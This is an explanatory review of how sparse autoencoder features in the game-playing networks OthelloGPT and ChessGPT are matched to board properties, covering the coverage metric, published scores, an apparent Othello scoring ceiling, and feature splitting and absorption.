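# Feature splitting, absorption and composition when matching learned features to game rules

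## What does it mean for a learned feature to match a game rule?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small neural networks used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers train an SAE on the internal activity of a larger network to break that activity into parts a person can name. These parts, called features or latents, are learned without labels, so someone then has to work out what each one stands for. This is hard to do rigorously for a network trained on ordinary text, because nobody has a complete list of what such a network represents. It is easier for board games, because a short program can identify the positions that have a knight on f3, and a researcher can then check whether some feature is active in exactly those positions.

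### The test networks

Most of this work uses two networks. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's chatbots) with a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, only to predict the next move from the moves so far. Nothing in the training data described the rules, or even the existence of a board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorised games cannot account for this, because a copy trained without the quarter of the game tree that follows one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

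*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) extended the experiment to chess. The eight-layer ChessGPT learned from 16 million human games on the website Lichess, written in standard notation (such as 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3). It reads and predicts this text one character at a time, and its moves are legal 99.6% of the time. Because the games come from real players, it also learned some strategy, and it won 46% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish.

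Neither network ever receives a picture of the board, so a record of the board, if there is one, must sit in the activations: the numbers that one layer passes to the next, 512 of them at each step in both networks. The usual instrument for finding it is a linear probe. This is a classifier that a researcher trains, with labels, to predict some fact from the activations, and it may do no more than form a weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each possible answer. A square on a chessboard has 13 possible states (empty, or one of six pieces in either colour), and the probe for that square computes

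$$P = \mathrm{softmax}(A \cdot W)$$

where $A$ is the activation vector, $W$ is a 512 × 13 table of weights, and softmax turns the 13 sums into probabilities. The board is not a linear function of the move list, so a probe this simple can do well only if the network has already done most of the work of tracking the pieces.

When Li and colleagues used linear probes to classify the squares of the Othello board as black, white or empty, the error rate never fell below 20%, and only non-linear probes did well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was the labels. OthelloGPT predicts the moves of both sides, and its activations record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy,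 against about 75% with the colours. Linear probes also worked well in chess, where Karvonen trained separate ones for White's moves and Black's moves. The best classified 99.1% of squares correctly in the eight-layer network, compared with 75.0% for probes on a copy with random weights.

A probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether ChessGPT uses it, Karvonen erased a particular piece from the network's internal board by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, then sampled new moves. In the eight-layer network, 90.4% of these moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 41.0% when the activations were left unchanged. The internal board therefore affects play, though the edits also blurred the record of nearby pieces. Studies of sparse autoencoders use a linear probe's score as a ceiling because the probe learns from labels and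 can use all 512 activation values at once.

### Rules, and facts about positions

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A disc must go on an empty square and flank the opponent, which means trapping a straight line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses the turn.

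Chess notation names the columns a to h and the rows 1 to 8, counting from White's side, so f3 is the square in the sixth column and third row. A king under attack is in check, and its owner must end the attack on the next move. A piece is pinned if moving it would expose its own king to capture. Castling moves the king and a rook together, and a player keeps the right to castle only while neither has moved. En passant lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares and landed beside it, but only on the very next move.

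Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, turned such facts into test items. They define a board property (their term is "board state property") as a function

$$g : \{\text{game boards}\} \to \{0, 1\}$$

that returns 1 if the fact holds on a given board and 0 if it does not. Twelve kinds of piece and 64 squares give 768 chess properties of the form "white knight on f3", and two kinds of disc give 128 for Othello. For chess they add strategic properties: check, pin, castling rights, an available en passant capture and several others, and also, for every square, whether the opponent threatens it and whether the player to move can legally move there.

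"Board" has to cover more than the arrangement of the pieces. Castling rights and en passant depend on earlier moves, so the program that computes them must also track those moves. The wording of a property also has to suit the network. Karvonen and colleagues found a feature that looked like a detector for "knight on e2 or e7", an odd pair of squares. They suggest it may respond to a single fact from the perspective of the player to move, that the opponent has a knight on the e column, one square in front of the opponent's back row. That square is e2 when Black is to move and e7 when White is. They avoided the problem in their measurements by taking activations only from the point just before White's move.

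None of these properties is a rule. "There is a knight on f3" describes one position, whereas the rule for how a knight moves applies to every position and limits what the next one can be. The legal-move properties come closest, but even they record only what the rules permit on a single board. In practice, "matching features to game rules" nearly always means matching them to board properties. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of the chess network Maia-2, still checks its sparse autoencoders against 93 labelled facts of this kind, 64 about where pieces are and 29 about such things as checks and open files.

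A few studies examine the rules themselves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to find neurons whose activity follows a rule. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) divided the rules of Othello into three (play on an empty square, flank an opposing disc, move in turn) and trained linear probes that distinguished legal moves from illegal ones and one kind of violation from another. They argue that reading the board out of a network reveals little about whether the network has captured the structure of the game. In support, they cite Vafa and colleagues, who studied a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games. That network could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. A feature could match a board property perfectly even in a network that breaks the rules in this way.

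### How a sparse autoencoder works

Many researchers gave up on looking for features in single neurons because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, but the network can still tell the features apart as long as only a few are active at once.

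Researchers have recently disputed how much mixing there is. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata proposed as a working hypothesis that researchers had misread the classic examples. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B produced an estimate that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output rather than what makes them fire, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Othello probing work, objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look mixed. The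 dispute concerns language and image models. If Cammarata is right, the case for needing a sparse autoencoder is weaker, but one can still ask what a given autoencoder's features match.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. The encoder computes the strengths. For each feature it forms a weighted sum of the numbers in $\mathbf{x}$, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature stays at exactly zero until its sum is large enough. The decoder then multiplies every direction by its strength and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Training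 adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, charges for the total strength of all features and so pushes most of them to zero on any one input. The number $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error the training will accept in return for less activity. (Karvonen and colleagues leave the error unsquared in their standard version, which does not alter the idea.)

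Each unit of the autoencoder, called a dictionary feature, has separate encoder and decoder weights. The encoder sets the condition under which the feature fires, and the decoder sets the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it does, so the two can differ. Bricken and colleagues found that features with similar decoder directions often have encoder weights that point further apart, which helps keep one feature from firing on the other's inputs.

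The full set of directions is called the dictionary, and it normally has several times more directions than the activation vector has dimensions. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features on the game networks' 512-dimensional activations after the sixth layer. L0 is the average number of features active on one input. Raising $\lambda$ lowers L0 and usually makes the reconstruction worse. The loss rewards only accurate reconstruction from few active features, and no term in it refers to game concepts such as knights or pins.

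### What counts as a match

A feature's strength is a number, while a board property is a yes or a no. To compare them one has to decide when the feature counts as firing. The simplest choice is any strength above zero; Karvonen and colleagues also try higher cut-offs, set as a fraction of the largest value the feature reaches. Three scores then describe the fit between a feature and a property. Precision ($P$) is the share of the positions where the feature fires in which the property holds. Recall ($R$) is the share of the positions where the property holds in which the feature fires. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

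$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a feature cannot earn a high F1 on precision alone.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 positions have a white knight on f3, so the property's base rate (its share of all positions) is 20%. If a feature fires on exactly those 200 positions, its precision and recall are both 200/200 = 1, and its F1 is 2 × 1 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1. Accuracy would be a poor substitute for these scores, because a feature that never fires is right on the 800 positions without the knight, which makes it 80% accurate even though its recall is zero.

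Many researchers hope to find such a match for every property. Cao and colleagues describe the goal of sparse autoencoders as a one-to-one mapping between learned features and interpretable concepts. In chess, this would mean one feature for "white knight on f3", another for "white knight on g5", and so on. Coverage measures how close a dictionary comes to this goal by taking the best F1 that any single feature reaches for each property and averaging over properties.

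Games suit this test because the correct answers are known. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) made an early case for chess because the exact state of the world is known and changes deterministically. Karvonen and colleagues add that board states are explicit, objective and easy to enumerate. A program can therefore label millions of positions unambiguously. However, these labels describe the board and may not match what the network represents. Linear probes on ChessGPT reach an F1 of 1.00 for check but only 0.67 for pins, so a dictionary may lack a good pin feature because the network has no clean linear representation of pins. Researchers also choose which properties to label, and a network may track others that they didn't think of.

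Even when the network represents a board property cleanly, the one-to-one match can fail. One cause is splitting, where several narrower features each cover part of the property. Instead of a single feature for "white knight on f3", a dictionary might contain one that fires when the knight is there before White has castled and another that fires when it is there afterwards.

In absorption, a general feature fails to fire in cases where a more specific feature fires and carries the general content in its decoder direction. For example, a feature might fire whenever an enemy piece attacks the queen, except when the attacker is a rook. In the rook case, a separate feature for rook attacks on the queen fires instead, and its decoder direction already includes "queen under attack". The term comes from *A is for Absorption* (2024), which also covers splitting.

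Composition occurs when one feature represents a combination of board properties, usually a conjunction. Karvonen and colleagues report many features that identify a configuration of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3.

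## How closely do single features match board properties in chess and Othello?

The best sparse autoencoders of 2024 got about halfway to a one-to-one match between features and board properties. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 of them for each game and scored them by coverage, which takes the best F1 score that any single feature reaches for each board property and averages these scores across properties. For pieces on squares, the highest coverage was 0.48 in chess and 0.52 in Othello, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98 and 0.99. Newer feature dictionaries have scored about the same. Factors other than poor features can also lower coverage. In Othello, a quirk in the scoring program probably reduces it by a third.

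### How coverage works

Coverage first turns each feature into a yes-or-no classifier. Let $f_i^{\max}$ be the greatest strength that feature $i$ reaches over a large sample of game text. (Karvonen's blog post about the work, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, gives the size of the sample as 256,000 tokens, which in chess means 256,000 characters.) For a cut-off $t$, the classifier is

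$$\phi_{i,t}(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_i(\mathbf{x}) > t \cdot f_i^{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a feature's greatest strength is 10, a cut-off of 0.2 means the feature counts as firing only when its strength exceeds 2. Karvonen and colleagues try ten cut-offs, from 0 to 0.9.

A higher cut-off usually raises precision, and it either lowers recall or leaves it unchanged. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 positions have a white knight on f3. With a cut-off of 0, a feature might fire on 300 positions, 180 of which have the knight. Its precision is then 0.60, its recall 0.90 and its F1 0.72. With a cut-off of 0.2, it might fire on 170 positions, 160 of which have the knight, and its F1 rises to 0.86. With a cut-off of 0.5, it might fire on only 60 positions, all with the knight. Its precision rises to 1.00, but its F1 falls to 0.46 because it misses 140 of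 the 200 positions with the knight.

The blog post describes feature 172 in one of the chess dictionaries, whose precision rises with the activation cut-off. A white knight stood on f3 in 98% of the positions where the feature fired at all, and in 100% of those where it exceeded 20% of its maximum. A black bishop stood on g4 in 79% of the positions where the feature fired at all, and in 98% of those where it exceeded 50% of its maximum.

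The next step is to compute F1 for every combination of feature, cut-off and property. With 8,192 features and the 768 piece-on-square properties of chess, that makes about 63 million scores. Coverage keeps the best score for each property and averages them. Karvonen and colleagues print the formula as

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_t \max_i F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

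where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of properties. This version lets each property have its own cut-off. Their text describes something slightly different: they compute coverage once for each cut-off, with the same cut-off for all properties, and report the best result, which usually comes from 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

The two versions can give different scores. In a test with only two properties, the best features might score 0.9 on the first and 0.3 on the second at a cut-off of 0, and 0.5 and 0.7 at a cut-off of 0.2. The printed formula averages 0.9 and 0.7, for a coverage of 0.8, while a shared cut-off gives 0.6 at either value. A shared cut-off can never give a higher coverage than the formula, so if the published numbers use one, they are slightly stricter than the formula suggests. They probably use a shared cut-off, because Cao and colleagues, who ran the same test suite in 2026, also describe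 it with one cut-off for all properties.

A dictionary reaches a coverage of 1 only if it has a perfect classifier for every property. All properties count equally, so "white king on h8", which is very rare, counts as much as "white knight on f3". The definition also allows one feature to be the best match for several properties.

### The scores from 2024

Karvonen and colleagues trained each dictionary on 300 million activations from the sixth layer, varying the training method and the strength of the sparsity penalty. They took their chess measurements at the full stop after each move number, because partway through a move, such as at the "f" in "Nf3", there is no definite board to compare with.

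The chess evaluation covers 768 piece-on-square properties and 140 strategic ones. Of the strategic properties, 12 are single facts, such as check, and 128 are about threats and legal moves on each square. Othello has no strategic list because OthelloGPT was trained on random moves.

The best coverage for pieces or discs on squares was as follows.

| | Chess | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.27 |
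| Sparse autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The first row is a control, a network with random weights that has learned nothing about the game. Among thousands of features, some will match a property by luck or because they respond to something simple in the move text, and the control's score measures how much coverage comes from such matches alone. The trained networks score well above it in both games.

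Coverage also differed between dictionaries that were equally good by the older measures researchers usually use, which are L0 and how well the network still predicts moves when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Dictionaries with 8,192 features had higher coverage than those with 4,096.

An earlier report on OthelloGPT, which Cao and colleagues cite, was more discouraging, since its sparse autoencoder found only 9 of 180 board properties. The report counted a property as found when a feature's AUROC for it exceeded 0.9. AUROC is the probability that the feature is stronger on a random position where the property holds than on a random position where it does not. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, "mine" or "yours", which makes 192 properties, and linear probes passed the same test for 180 of them. The other 12 concern the four centre squares, which are occupied from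 the start of the game.

The number later rose to 33, the figure in Karvonen's post, after changes to the autoencoder and to the layer it was trained on. The experiment was also a harder case than the 2024 experiment that followed, because the researchers had trained their own copy of OthelloGPT, which got legal moves wrong about 5% of the time, and their dictionary had only 1,024 features. All nine original matches were detectors for empty squares. Karvonen and colleagues ignore empty squares, so none of the nine would have raised their coverage score. The two results are therefore hard to compare directly, though both experiments produced far fewer clean matches than linear probes would suggest.

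### Which properties have a good match?

Scores differ widely between properties, which the averages don't show. The next table compares the F1 of a linear probe on ChessGPT with the best coverage of a sparse autoencoder on ChessGPT and of one on the random network. In a fork, one piece attacks two or more valuable enemy pieces at once. "Ambiguous move" means that two pieces of the same type can reach the same square, so the notation has to specify which one moved.

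| Board property | Linear probe | Coverage, trained network | Coverage, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| In check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| En passant capture available | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player to move has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Castling rights (either side) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Kingside castling rights | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
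| Queenside castling rights | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Threatened squares (average of 64) | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Legal destination squares (average of 64) | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Ambiguous move available | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Piece on square (average of 768) | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
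| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

This table gives 0.41 for pieces on squares, although the headline result is 0.48. Karvonen and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Some of the high scores are weak evidence that a feature represents the board. The best feature for "has a queen" reaches 0.96, but one from the random network reaches 0.93. Players usually still have their queen early in the game and often lose it later, so a feature that tracks the move number can score well without representing the board. Karvonen and colleagues explain the random network's high scores this way, and add that castling has its own symbol in the notation. Almost any feature that fires often also gets a fairly high F1 on properties that hold in many positions.

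The properties rank differently when judged by how much higher the trained network scores than the random one. That margin is 0.84 for en passant and 0.30 for pieces on squares, but only 0.03 for the queen and 0.02 for "can give check". The score of 0.41 for pieces on squares is therefore better evidence than the queen's 0.96 that the dictionary has captured something ChessGPT learned.

Coverage for the piece-on-square features is 42% of the probe's score, the lowest proportion in the table, while even pins reach 49%. This is surprising because a piece's location is the simplest kind of fact on the list, and the probe identifies it almost perfectly.

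The perfect score for check seems to depend on how moves are written, a problem that the comparison with the random network does not reveal. In chess notation, a move that gives check ends in a plus sign, as in "Nd4+". In a five-day project, Kutasov and Steinberg studied 30 features that Karvonen and colleagues' measures had identified as perfect classifiers of check. When they deleted the plus sign but left the move unchanged, these features almost never fired.

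When Kutasov and Steinberg activated the features artificially, ChessGPT became more likely to move its king, as a player in check often must. But the features seem to depend on the plus sign that marks check rather than on the arrangement of the pieces. ChessGPT can also detect check without the sign, since it predicts the sign about 97% of the time when given the text up to where it belongs. With the sign missing, the probability of a legal move fell from about 100% to 60%, which Kutasov and Steinberg consider higher than one would expect if the network had no other record of the check. A feature can therefore reach a coverage of 1.00 by responding to a label in the input. The same shortcut may contribute to the linear probe's score of 1.00, although they did not test this.

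### Newer scores

Later dictionaries have stayed close to the 2024 range. Cao and colleagues scored eight designs on OthelloGPT, each with 8,192 features, and the best coverage was again near 0.5. They used activations from the same point in the network, which they call layer 5 because they count from zero, and included dictionaries released by Karvonen and colleagues. In chess, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports similar peak scores across several designs.

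The highest newer chess score comes from a network without a sparse autoencoder. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained new eight-layer networks on the same Lichess games and treated the neurons inside one layer as the features. Coverage reached 0.53 when that layer had 8,192 neurons, four times the usual number for a network of this size. A sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on the ordinary network scored 0.45. Their MoE-X design, which sends each input through only a few of its sub-networks, scored 0.428, compared with 0.356 for a conventional network with the same number of active parameters.

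The 0.53 comes from different networks than ChessGPT, so it is not strictly an improvement on the 0.48 from 2024. It does show that coverage of about one half is possible without a sparse autoencoder. Karvonen's post had already noted that OthelloGPT's neurons scored surprisingly well on the same measure.

*Playing Dumb* also takes the best single feature for each of its 93 chess facts, but scores it by AUROC instead of F1. It uses the total score to decide when to stop training and which dictionary to keep. AUROC needs no cut-off and does not depend on how common a property is, so the results cannot be converted into coverage.

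### Misses with other causes

A property may score low because of the network itself, rather than because the dictionary has divided the property up or merged it with something else. This may apply to properties other than pins, since linear probes on ChessGPT score below 0.95 for 6 of the 15 entries in the table above, including forks (0.68) and the chance to capture a queen (0.66). Karvonen and colleagues conclude that ChessGPT probably does not represent these properties linearly, and say that further experiments are needed to establish whether it represents them at all. A fork feature with an F1 of 0.38 is poor, but the right benchmark for it is the linear probe's 0.68 rather than a perfect score of 1.

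Other chess networks may do better. In *Playing Dumb*, linear probes on Maia-2 average about 96% accuracy over 172 concepts, including several kinds of fork and pin. Unlike ChessGPT, Maia-2 receives the positions of the pieces as input, so it doesn't have to reconstruct them from a list of moves.

The two sets of scores may be closer than they look, however, because the Maia-2 probes were trained and tested on samples in which each concept was present half the time. Suppose forks occur in 5% of ordinary positions, and a probe is right 96% of the time whether or not there is a fork. In 1,000 positions, it finds 48 of the 50 forks and raises 38 false alarms. Its precision is 48/86, or 0.56, and its F1 is 0.71, about the same as the probe on ChessGPT. If forks are that rare, the difference in measurement could explain the whole gap.

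For discs on squares in Othello, the probe gives a more reliable upper limit on how well features can match. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tests whether the network contains a second copy of the board that a probe might miss. The researchers trained a probe for each square, with an accuracy of 99.4%, then removed the directions the probe used from the activations. A new probe trained on what remained was right 33% of the time, which is chance level for three possible answers. So, as far as linear methods can detect, the board is recorded only in the directions the original probes found. A sparse autoencoder that reconstructed the activations well would have to preserve those directions, even if it spread them over many features.

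A feature sometimes scores poorly because the labels don't match the property the network uses. Earlier probing work on OthelloGPT found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, and *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) labels its squares in the same way. Suppose a feature fires exactly when the player to move has a disc on c4, but a researcher tests it against the label "black disc on c4". If Black and White are equally likely to be on move and to hold the square, half of the feature's firings will come on White's turns, when the disc is white, and the feature will miss half of the black discs. Its precision, recall and F1 will all be 0.5, even though it perfectly detects the property the network uses. Karvonen and colleagues label Othello squares from the perspective of the player to move, so this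 error does not explain their low scores.

The network may also not store facts about different squares as separate items. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* points out that the square and the owner of the disc are distinct concepts. Its probe builds the direction for "mine on c4" by combining a set of numbers for c4 with a set for "mine", and it uses the same "mine" set for every square. Cao and colleagues trained such a probe with 57.6% as many parameters as an ordinary linear probe, and it was almost as accurate (99.2% against 99.4%). Coverage tests for a separate feature for each combination of square and owner, but the network may not organise the information that way.

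The choice of labels can also make a dictionary look better than it is. Most chess pieces stay on their starting squares for the first several moves, so a feature that detects the early part of a game can predict a rook on a1 without representing the board. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder on the first layer of ChessGPT, where linear probes find very little information about the board. They could reconstruct the board from its features with an F1 of 0.52 when they counted pieces on their starting squares, but only 0.01 when they ignored them. They therefore excluded these pieces from the published piece-on-square results. The same change lowered the linear probe's score only from 0.99 to 0.98.

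### The ceiling on Othello coverage

Leaving out properties created a problem of its own in Othello. Cao and colleagues report that the test suite removes the 64 "empty" properties from the labels but still divides the total by all 192. The 64 missing properties each contribute zero, so even a dictionary with a perfect feature for every disc would score only

$$\frac{128}{192} = 0.667$$

They left their own scores uncorrected to keep them comparable with those from 2024, which implies that the published 0.52 is subject to the same ceiling. If so, the average over the 128 properties that count is

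$$0.52 \times \frac{192}{128} = 0.78$$

The evidence for this correction is good but indirect. Karvonen and colleagues define only 128 Othello properties, and their formula divides by the number of properties, so someone who read only their paper would expect no ceiling. But Cao and colleagues ran the released test suite on some of the released dictionaries and got scores close to 0.52.

The score for the random network supports the correction too. Over a full Othello game the board holds about 34 discs on average, so each player owns roughly 27% of the squares. A feature that fired in every position would have a recall of 1 and an average precision of about 0.27, which works out to an F1 of about 0.4. A dictionary needs only one such feature to reach that level for every property, yet the published score for the random network is 0.27. Two thirds of 0.4 is 0.27, just what the ceiling predicts.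 (This check assumes that the dictionary contains a feature that fires nearly all the time, which is common but not certain.)

The linear probe's score of 0.99 exceeds the ceiling of 0.667, so the ceiling cannot apply to it. The published table therefore seems to compare scores calculated in two different ways, and the gap between the best Othello dictionary and the probe is probably about 0.21 instead of 0.47.

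No one has reported a similar ceiling for chess, but one can calculate how low it could be. If the program divides by all 13 possible states of each of the 64 squares, it divides by 832 properties. The test ignores 96 of these, the 64 for empty squares and the 32 for pieces on their starting squares. Another 32 are impossible because a pawn can never stand on the first or last row. That would leave 704 properties and a ceiling of 0.85, and correcting for this ceiling would raise the best chess score from 0.48 to 0.57. If the program divides by the 768 properties that the paper defines, the correction is smaller.

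In chess, therefore, a gap of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 remains between single features and linear probes, depending on how one counts. The probes show that ChessGPT's activations contain the location of nearly every piece, and Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt most of the board by combining features, with an F1 of 0.85. The dictionary retains most of the information, but for many squares no single feature is enough to recover it.

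## How does one board property get divided among several features?

Splitting usually appears when researchers train a larger dictionary on the same network. Several narrow features replace a broad feature from the smaller dictionary, each covering part of what the broad one covered. Bricken and colleagues first described this in dictionaries of different sizes trained on a one-layer language model. The dictionary with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

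The three features together fired on roughly the same text as the original. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it fired on strings that decode to readable text. The split also matched a difference in the model's predictions. After a single digit, the model predicts something other than a digit, because the tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. A split can therefore reveal a distinction the network makes that nobody had thought to look for.

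Features for common words split much further. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. A broad feature for "the" in mathematical prose made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely, while a narrower one for machine-learning text did the same for "dataset" and "classifier".

In chess, a wide dictionary might divide "white knight on f3" by opening, with one feature for games that began 1.e4 and another for games that began 1.d4. It might also divide the property by phase of the game, or by neighbouring pieces, with separate features for the knight with and without a bishop on g2. A feature for the knight and bishop together is also a case of composition. Whether it looks like a fragment of one property or a combination of two depends on which property the researcher tests.

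### Why training favours narrow features

A network's activations for the same board property vary a little with context, and narrow features can follow that variation more closely than a broad one can. Suppose a network represents a knight on f3 as a vector of length 1 plus a perpendicular vector of length 0.3, which points one way before White castles and the opposite way afterwards. The table compares three ways of reconstructing the combined vector, using the loss from the first section (squared error plus $\lambda$ times total strength) with $\lambda = 0.1$.

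| Features in the dictionary | Active at once | Squared error | Total strength | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general feature | 1 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.190 |
| A general feature and one for each shift | 2 | 0 | 1.30 | 0.130 |
| One feature before castling, one after | 1 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.104 |

The split has the lowest loss because it reconstructs the vector exactly with only one active feature. The middle option contains a general feature that would match the board property perfectly, but its loss is higher because two features must be active at once.

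Splitting takes up an extra place in the dictionary that could have gone to another property. In this example, the split lowers the loss by 0.086 whenever the knight is on f3. If that is 20% of positions, the average reduction is 0.017. A feature for a piece placement that the dictionary lacks entirely would lower the loss by about 0.9 whenever that placement occurred. But if it occurred in only one position in 1,000, the average reduction would be 0.0009, about a nineteenth as much. Subdividing a common property therefore lowers the average loss more than learning a rare one, even though coverage gives both properties equal weight. This may be one reason a dictionary with 4,096 features can lack a good match for many of the 768 piece-on-square properties.

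It is less clear what a split reveals about the network itself. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of very specific "true features", which a small dictionary summarises and a larger one shows in finer detail. They also consider that the network might represent "the" and "physics text" separately, and that the sparsity penalty might lead the autoencoder to merge them into "the in physics text" to keep fewer features active. They think the network does have some of these combined features, because a specific feature can allow sharper predictions than the sum of two general ones.

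In chess, a linear probe that uses only one direction for each piece and square scores 0.98 on average, which is evidence that general directions are available. ChessGPT's activations for a knight on f3 may vary with the opening, but they have enough in common to identify the knight. A dictionary with only narrow knight features has not isolated what they have in common.

### Counting splits

*A is for Absorption* detects splits with k-sparse probes, linear classifiers that may use only *k* dictionary features. It first trains a classifier on all the features, with a penalty that drives most weights towards zero, then keeps the *k* features with the largest weights and trains a new classifier on those alone. It repeats this for every *k* from 1 to 15 and counts a split whenever one more feature raises F1 by more than 0.03. The researchers chose that threshold after inspecting clear cases,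 in which F1 rose by 0.05 to 0.1.

The test property was the first letter of a word, in dictionaries for the language model Gemma 2 2B. In one dictionary with about 16,000 features, two features matched "starts with L", one firing on words with a lowercase "l" and the other on words with a capital "L". The probe's F1 score jumped when it could use both. For the letter "N", F1 stayed roughly level as *k* increased, which suggests that one feature already captured most of the property.

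The same procedure would work for a knight on f3. Suppose 200 positions have the knight, and three features divide them into groups of 120, 76 and 4 with no false alarms. The first feature alone gives an F1 of 0.75, the first two together give 0.99, and all three give 1.00. The test would count the first two features as a split and leave out the third.

A threshold of this kind can miss very fine splits. If 64 equally large features divided a property between them, adding a second feature to the first would raise F1 by slightly less than 0.03, and the test would not detect the split. F1 can also rise for reasons other than splitting. If the second feature fired on the first one's false positives, the probe would give it a negative weight and F1 would improve, although the two features do not share the property. Absorption can raise F1 too, because the absorbing feature helps the probe identify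 the cases the first feature misses.

The researchers found more splits per letter in dictionaries with a lower L0 (fewer features active at once). A possible reason, based on the table above, is that the general feature with its two adjustments has a higher penalty than the split, by 0.026 when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and by five times that when $\lambda$ is 0.5. The researchers do not regard splitting as a defect in itself, because the two "L" features are easy to find and some tasks may call for the distinction.

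### Moving features between dictionaries

A wider dictionary might only subdivide what a smaller one already contains. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving features from one dictionary to another, a method they call stitching. They used eight dictionaries for the language model GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features each, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

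The basic operation is to copy one feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the feature added information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and it is called novel. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that content and the reconstruction now includes it twice. This kind is called a reconstruction feature, and it can only replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

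Testing every combination would take too long, so the features were sorted by decoder direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In GPT-2, a feature counted as novel if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. This cut-off predicted fairly well whether adding the feature would help.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, or 43%, were new compared with the smallest. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. Where it fired, the smaller dictionary's error was 3.29, against 2.52 for the larger one. Elsewhere the gap was narrower, at 2.70 against 2.23. The share of new features depends on the cut-off, which the researchers set by inspection, using 0.4 for Gemma.

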